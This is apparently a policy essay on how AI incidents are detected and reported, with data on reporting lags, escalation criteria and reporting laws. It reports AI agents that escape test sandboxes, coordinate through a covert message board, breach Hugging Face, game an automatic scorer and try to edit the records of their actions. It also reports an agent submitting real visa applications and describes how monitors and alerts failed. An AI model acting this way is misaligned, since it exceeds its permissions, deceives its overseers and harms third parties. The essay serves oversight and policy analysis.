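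Reporting delays distort counts for the latest months most, because many of those months' cases have not been reported yet. If half of this month's cases are reported later, a harm that has just doubled looks unchanged. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days. A few very late reports pull this average up, and the fitted delay curve implies a median of about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day.

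People draw strong conclusions from these records anyway. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that what it called a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### A test on driverless cars

Public health officials often can't count cases accurately, but they still have to judge whether an epidemic is growing. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts do the same for each type of AI harm, using six phases:

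1. Nobody has recorded a case.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are increasing faster than use of the technology, and no effective controls exist.
4. Cases have settled at a high level, still without effective controls.
5. Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Cases are rare because the controls work.

Early warning depends on recognising the third phase quickly, and this requires figures on use as well as on incidents.

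California offers a rare chance to test whether researchers can identify the phases from the AIID. Companies that test driverless cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues classified each month from January 2019 onwards twice, once from the AIID and once from the state's collision records. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions.

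The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Given how often each source produced each phase, chance alone would have made them agree in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. So for driverless cars, the AIID contained almost no information about the phase that the official records showed.

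The comparison is a little unfair to the AIID, which had no entry in 46 of the 85 months. The state recorded at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39, the sources matched 13 times, which is still poor because chance would have produced about eight matches. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the dates given in the paper span only 74 months.

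The likely reason for the mismatch is that journalists cover striking crashes, whereas companies must report minor ones too. Late reporting doesn't explain it, since shifting one series by up to six months produced no significant correlation. The AIID data also missed three of the five dates on which the pattern of collisions changed.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the individual reports. Using only the AIID, they identified that Waymo had its first incident in California in 2016, and that its competitor Cruise arrived in 2022 and withdrew in 2023. But they already knew this history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel would have recognised the changes as they happened.

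Hindsight also limits their second case, deepfakes. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, they date a lasting increase in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. They found this using data up to September 2025, which wasn't available in March 2022. Their measure of the software's use, the number of people who had bookmarked it on the site GitHub, is also very rough.

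### Which incidents would raise an alarm

Once an incident is known, somebody has to decide whether it deserves a wider response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for this decision from AI laws and from rules in fields such as health and finance.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause, and how certain is this? |
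| 2. Scope | Does an existing rule exclude the case, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with recent ones, so that assessors should judge them together? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
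| 6. Spread | Does containment require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

An incident can lead to escalation (international coordination), an alert that shares information, or no action. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents.

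| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using Claude Code; mass production of non-consensual sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a network of websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
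| No action | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; a school shooting by a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI allegedly failed to report to the authorities |

The last three failed the criteria for different reasons. Existing exemptions for military AI excluded the targeting case. The school shooting failed because AI was not a cause of the attack, although OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. The criteria therefore miss a case in which a company had a warning and allegedly didn't pass it on.

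In the ricin case, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison, but nobody confirmed that AI had played a part, so the case failed criterion 1 and the assessment stopped. If the suspect's chat history showed that an AI model had explained how to make ricin, the case would pass criterion 1. It would also pass criterion 2, since no exemption applies, and would trigger immediate escalation at criterion 3 even without a victim. The police have the suspect and the AI company has the chat history, so neither can establish alone whether AI played a part.

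One fix would be to treat "unknown" differently from "no" when the possible harm is catastrophic, and to ask AI companies to search their logs. That would create some false alarms, but searching a log takes little effort.

Current laws probably wouldn't require anyone to report this case, even if AI had helped. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, companies mostly have to report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, they don't have to report even a theft of model weights unless it leads to death or injury. Health law is stricter, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox.

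The laws also treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and an assessor might rate any one of them as only moderately severe. Criterion 4 allowed the researchers to judge the images together. For continuous harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health, they recommend measuring the normal level and raising an alarm when it changes, as banks do for fraud.

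These results depend heavily on judgement. The researchers both designed and applied the criteria, and no independent team checked whether others would reach the same results. The paper rates the deepfakes as severe in aggregate, but not in any single category of harm.

### Who must report, and by when

The main laws apply to different companies and count different events.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline | Status |
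|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Main duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the act. The code gives 2, 10 or 15 days as above, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Duty in force since August 2025, code voluntary |
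| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |

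Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, changed who receives some reports but did not change the reporting deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). In the jurisdictions the paper covers, which exclude the United States and China, only three provisions combine a reporting deadline with a penalty for failing to report, and two of them are from the EU.

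SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury from a breach of a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. New York has adopted the same definition. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could qualify only under the fourth kind.

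Organisations harmed by an AI agent may have their own duty to report. A 2022 US law on critical infrastructure, CIRCIA, will require organisations such as water utilities to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that they won't be able to wait until their investigation is finished. The final rule needed to bring this duty into effect was still pending in autumn 2026.

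### The federal practices of October 2026

Ordinary cybersecurity rules assume that an intruder attacks a system. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told the US government that its definitions don't fit harm caused by an AI agent that has permission to act.

On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published new definitions of control incidents and near misses in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the means of human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company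 is harmed. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted visa applications there. It had gone outside the boundaries its operator had set, though it hadn't hacked anything.

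"Uninstructed" also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads. This separates two problems, but it may delay reports, because a company often won't know at first whether somebody hijacked its agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder objects that the practices are written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while victims usually do neither.

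NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued voluntary practices that call for companies to notify affected parties, meet existing legal duties and then share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should inform the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, which sets no firm deadline.

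The National Law Review's advice on detection may prove more useful than its advice on reporting. It lists monitors that an agent can't reach and "canaries", decoys that reveal when the agent has gone where it shouldn't. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report suspicious behaviour to them, since a victim may notice an intruding agent before its developer does.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force asked for more in the week before the practices appeared, telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that accounts of the demand included no sanctions or way to monitor compliance. The demand therefore puts political pressure on companies without giving them a clear legal deadline.

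The task force has put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists updated incident-response guidelines and better information sharing as future work.

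### Deadlines and doubling times

The table shows how much a harm would grow between its discovery and a report filed on the last permitted day.

| Deadline | Harm that doubles weekly | Harm that doubles daily |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 72 hours | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 15 days | 4.4 times | about 33,000 times |

In the earlier example of the containment inequality, a harm noticed at 100 cases could double ten more times before the available measures failed. If it doubled daily, a report after 15 days would arrive five days too late, even without counting the time officials need to respond. Even a report after 24 hours would be too late for a worm like Code Red.

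A company can still contain an incident on its own servers before it files a report. If the incident matters mainly as evidence of a larger danger, 15 days is a short delay, because the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow by only about 12% in that time at METR's doubling time of 89 days. The deadlines are therefore reasonable for informing lawmakers, but too long for warning potential victims of a fast-spreading harm.

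Shorter deadlines would not solve the main problem of late detection, because a deadline usually starts only when the company discovers the incident or has good reason to suspect it. One Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. With a 15-day deadline, a report on such a case could arrive 87 days after the event. A 24-hour deadline would cut this by only 16%, to 73 days.

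A reporting rule that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason to monitor their agents less closely, since they will then have less to report. Gomez and colleagues add that AI developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them. This is a good argument for mandatory reporting, but only if the law also requires adequate monitoring or lets outsiders check. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has said the government won't simply wait for companies' own accounts.

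Reporting can shorten the detection lag by combining signs that no single company would recognise. SC Media's *One report, many missions* points out that cyberattack campaigns often become visible only when somebody combines information from several victims. Suppose cases are spread evenly across ten companies, and each company needs to see ten before it recognises a pattern. Separately, they would notice after 100 cases in total, but an agency that received all their reports could notice after ten, which is 3.3 doublings earlier. If every report takes 15 days, however, the agency gains time only if cases take more than four and a half days to double. If reports take 24 hours, it gains time as long as cases take more than about seven hours to double.

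Incident reporting provides early warning only if the agency reads the reports and passes on what it learns. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assesses both whether a country has a reporting channel and whether officials have published records of specific incidents since 2024. An official reporting form is weak evidence of early warning if nobody can tell whether it has ever led to a response.

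### The case for reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

The United States created a national reporting system for aviation safety incidents in 1976. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects confidential reports and removes the names before sharing the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. International aviation rules also call for investigators to examine serious near misses without assigning blame.

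Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can reveal a recurring weakness sooner. If one agent escape in fifty does serious damage, a rule that covers only serious damage will on average leave 49 escapes unreported for each one reported. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define incidents to include events that could have caused harm. Hoefer notes that the think tank GovAI has recommended extending reporting regimes to near misses.

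One objection is that officials would receive more reports than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues warn that broader duties burden companies and authorities, especially if people have to review every report. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and one in ten thousand crossed a minor limit, it would file 100 reports a day. Officials who saw mostly trivial cases might miss the important one, much as the analysts Wohlstetter studied missed signals amid noise.

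A narrower definition of "incident" would help. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a system, explaining why it is safe enough. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents couldn't reach the internet during tests would report the first one that did, whether or not it caused harm. Developers could report minor events as weekly totals.

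Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. The National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that existing legal protections still apply. This could make reports slower and less frank, though it may be sensible legal advice.

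Giving AI companies the protection that aviation gives pilots who report mistakes would go too far if it freed the companies from paying for harm they caused. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a licence, while a large company could use immunity to avoid paying enormous damages. A law could instead bar plaintiffs from using a near-miss report as evidence, while still letting them sue over the harm and prove their case by other means.

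Some secrecy is also necessary, because criminals may learn from a detailed report how to defeat a safeguard that other companies still use. But too much secrecy would keep warnings from the people who need them. If United's report had gone only to a government file, the TWA crew would still not have known about the mountain. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

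Many airlines also analyse flight recorder data, so aviation doesn't depend entirely on pilots' honesty. The October practices call for AI companies to keep tamper-resistant logs of what their agents do. An independent auditor could search a random sample of these logs for near misses and compare them with the company's reports. If the company had reported only two of ten near misses in the sample, the true total would probably be about five times the reported one. This would estimate the share of cases that go unreported, which nobody has done for the AIID.

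## How quickly the 2026 AI agent incidents were noticed

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has an unusually complete public timeline because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents escaped and attacked it, have published dated accounts. The breach began while OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet, and without some of the safeguards that apply to OpenAI's customers.

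### Eight weeks of signs

The first signs came two months before the breach. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

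On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board and a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

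The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July, brought a rebuilt server online, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

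The repair worked for about a day. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had closed one flaw, but its research model had trained during the weeks when the board and internet access were available, and its agents soon found another flaw. Engineers could close each connection without understanding the model, but this did little to stop agents that had learned to look for connections.

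### From the breach to a name

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own commands there. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

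Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company had detected it "earlier this week". The attack ended on Monday 13 July, and OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping it, so Hugging Face probably detected it about two days after it began. By the time it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had informed law enforcement. It knew that the intruder was a system of AI agents but not which model powered them.

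On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents had spent four days breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems. On Sunday 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in those systems, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym tests. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that the agents were its own and said so publicly on 21 July.

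OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name by 17 July, the two companies would have identified the agents three days earlier by comparing evidence that day. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so neither had a reason to do so.

OpenAI's detection lag depends on which sign starts the clock.

| First sign | Days until OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
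|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | 69 |
| Agents reach the internet, 26 May | 55 |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 12 |
| Breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 |

In late July, the press put the detection delay at about a week. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which relays a Reuters investigation, dates the first escape attempt to 9 July. A month later, OpenAI's report dated the first signs to the spring. Early estimates of a detection delay will often be too short because investigators usually find the intrusion before they find the signs that preceded it.

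### Where the chain broke

The warning failed at a different link almost every time.

| Date | What people knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw the message board in use and forbidden internet access | The information didn't reach the leaders who would handle the July response |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff decided against stopping the test |
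| 5–7 July | Responders knew that somebody had taken over the server | They repaired the server but not the agents' behaviour, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI didn't | OpenAI had no monitor reading these agents' reasoning |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | It didn't yet suspect its own |
| 19–20 July | An alert led to a match with Hugging Face's evidence | Nothing, but the breach was already over |

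By 5 July two separate groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the people running the response still didn't know about it. The company needed a rule about who must be told when an agent goes outside its limits, because more monitoring would not have solved that problem.

OpenAI's blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Only the blog post's wording accepts fault, a difference that may interest the state attorneys general who are looking into the incident.

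Hindsight makes the missed signs look more obvious than they were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and rightly dismissed. Without that number, it is hard to judge the value of any one alert, as Boettiger and Hastings showed for collapsing populations. This excuses the internal team in May more than the responders in June, who had correctly worked out what was happening but seem to have thought it was acceptable in a hacking test. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since pausing an internal test for a few days doesn't hurt customers.

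All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend, and most of the attack on Hugging Face also happened on a weekend. This may be a coincidence. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been too slow.

Until 11 July, speed wasn't the main problem. The breach came 46 days after OpenAI's agents first accessed the internet without authorisation, 14 days after the June alert, and a little over three days after the agents got out again. Even a slow organisation can stop a test in two weeks. Once the agents were running commands at Hugging Face, they needed only half a day to gain control of several groups of machines. As with the Slammer worm, most of the time defenders could have used to respond had passed before the attack began.

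### Stopping the agents

OpenAI reacted much faster after the alert of 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked all runs of ExploitGym that day.

Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported all work with that family of models as stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family that it had only just found. The shutdown took ten days because OpenAI first had to find every copy, though in theory a company can switch off all copies on its own servers at once. The early measures had probably ended the dangerous activity by then, but a company facing a more capable system might not be able to rely on such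 measures.

The agents could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent that wanted to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used those credentials to disable the tool.

### Lags in other incidents

The Hugging Face breach was one of several events in the same chain, and other developers have also reported incidents. Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the breaches had occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

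| Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Date not established | 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the first |
| OpenAI agents write to a Hugging Face account, 26 May | By 26 August | Date not established | By 26 August, 92 days at most |
| OpenAI agents take over the package server, 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | Software maker told of the flaw on 6 July (10 days) | By 26 August, 61 days at most |
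| OpenAI agents enter the system of a customer of Modal, a cloud company, 9 July | By 28 July | Date not established | By 28 July, 19 days at most |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, 11 July | By Hugging Face around 13 July (2 days), by OpenAI on 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face found out for itself, and OpenAI confirmed the source on 20 July | 16 July (5 days) |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police, date not established | After 72 days | Date not established | Date not established |

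The table omits four other 2026 cases because they lack confirmed dates. They involve the Australian Medicare portal, a Google test of Gemini, visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, and test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute in July. An average lag would mean little because the table has so few complete rows.

The table shows how far apart the steps can be. OpenAI told the software maker about the flaw within a day of finding the takeover, but the public didn't learn what the agents had done with it until weeks later. Telling the maker first was sensible because the maker could repair the flaw, whereas publishing it first would mainly have helped criminals. It was less reasonable to keep other AI companies running similar tests waiting. A short notice in June or early July that agents had started to communicate through shared servers might have led those companies to check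 their own servers.

Publicity about one incident seems to help uncover others. Axios notes that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. The timing suggests that the companies searched their records because of what had happened to OpenAI. If so, the Hugging Face breach served as a warning, but it reached Anthropic more than two months after the first intrusion by its models.

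### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, the main victim, noticed the July attack a week before the developer did. It was an unusually capable victim, with its own security staff, AI experts and computing power. A dental practice or a town council would probably have noticed the same agents much later, or not at all.

OpenAI's staff and tools were the first to notice trouble on its own network, in late May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. But the company found the connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. The 19 July alert came from an attack on OpenAI's research systems, which the company says played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Tracing the breach to OpenAI might then have depended on Hugging Face following up the name of OpenAI's server.

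Hugging Face's own detection mattered for the same reason. Without it, the first outside notice would have been OpenAI's message of 20 July, a week after the attack actually ended, and the agents might have stayed in Hugging Face's systems until then.

Journalists found out how the breach had been handled, though they did not discover the breach itself. Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken about a week to realise what its agents had done, and that the agents had also reached a system at Modal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) set out the public timeline at the end of July. OpenAI had not yet said when it realised its models were responsible, but it gave that date in August.

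Outside evaluators were the last to examine the incident, and they changed the explanation for it. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look earned, and they tried to alter the records of their own actions. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to pass.

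The correction changes what the incident is a warning of. The first statement described stealing the answers to a test, a familiar kind of cheating, and anyone who had planned a response from it would have concentrated on protecting answer keys. The corrected account involves breaking into another company to study an examiner and then editing the evidence, which is closer to the concealment that makes IST's higher severity levels so difficult to observe.

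### What helped when detection was quick

Hugging Face caught the attack with the help of AI. The company uses a language model to search its security records for connections between signals that are too weak to justify an alarm on their own. After the attack, it used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Defenders who face thousands of automated actions over a weekend probably need similar tools, since nobody can read the records as fast as the attacking agents produce them.

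Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because it contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. Hugging Face benefits from this advice because its business is hosting open models, but the delay it describes was real. A commercial developer could remove this obstacle by approving security teams in advance.

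OpenAI has since extended a different kind of monitoring to tests like this one. A second AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and checks it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most internal programming work this way, but not the ExploitGym tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

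Other evidence makes this plausible. The agents discussed their plans openly, and a few refused to join in and wrote that the attack was unethical. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident, so a good result on the same incident is only weak evidence that they work. The company also hasn't said how many false alarms the system would have raised in those weeks, which matters because a detector that flagged every test would also have caught this incident.

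An earlier alert would not have helped if staff had treated it as they treated the one in June. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Staff who receive such an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. With a 30-minute target for sending the alert, the total lag would be about an hour, compared with a window of more than a day. In June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule would have required them to pause it, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe, which its staff evidently did not do at the time.

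These agents were also easier to catch than future ones may be. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. METR and Redwood likewise found that the agents put less effort into avoiding people than into avoiding automated checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would leave a monitor less to read.

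### What outsiders could not examine

OpenAI's account is more credible because the company chose to publish the embarrassing fact that it missed signs in May and June, but outsiders still have little means of checking it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July and describes how three people from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Forlini writes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, the period of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts it supplied. Neither period includes the events of late May.

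They also studied the agents' behaviour, not the staff's. They could establish why an agent joined the attack, but not why an employee let the June test continue or who had heard about the message board. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers. The public depends on OpenAI itself to explain what part its staff played in its slow detection of the problem. Forlini points out that OpenAI also has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

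Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement answers the suspicion of censorship, but not the objection that OpenAI set the questions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

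Hugging Face, the victim, found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, but such findings have limits too. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk theft in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was taken.

Most of these cases arose in tests, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave for ordinary customers. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Problems with a public product might also be noticed sooner, because OpenAI's tests had fewer monitors than its products.

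METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, far more than anyone has dated in detail. The lags measured so far probably understate the typical delay, because they can include only incidents that have already been noticed. Lists of incidents are also least complete for the most recent months. If an agent sent another false tip on 1 October 2026 and it took as long to surface as the one in Philadelphia, nobody would know about it until 12 December.

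## What companies and governments did after the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said publicly that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and two days later members of Congress were citing the breach in press releases. If the response since then has been too slow, it wasn't because the warning went unnoticed. The months up to early December are a natural test of whether a widely noticed AI incident leads to timely action, though this is only one case and has no control group.

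### What the companies stopped and restarted

| Response | What stopped | What restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Running frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code | Some smaller-scale training and tests by 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | The largest run, on 28 August |
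| Anthropic, announced on 31 August | External cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Date not established |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Date not established |

OpenAI's August pause applied only to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and expand monitoring. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).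 The largest run restarted ten days after the announcement, as OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following week.

In a broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The public learned this on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

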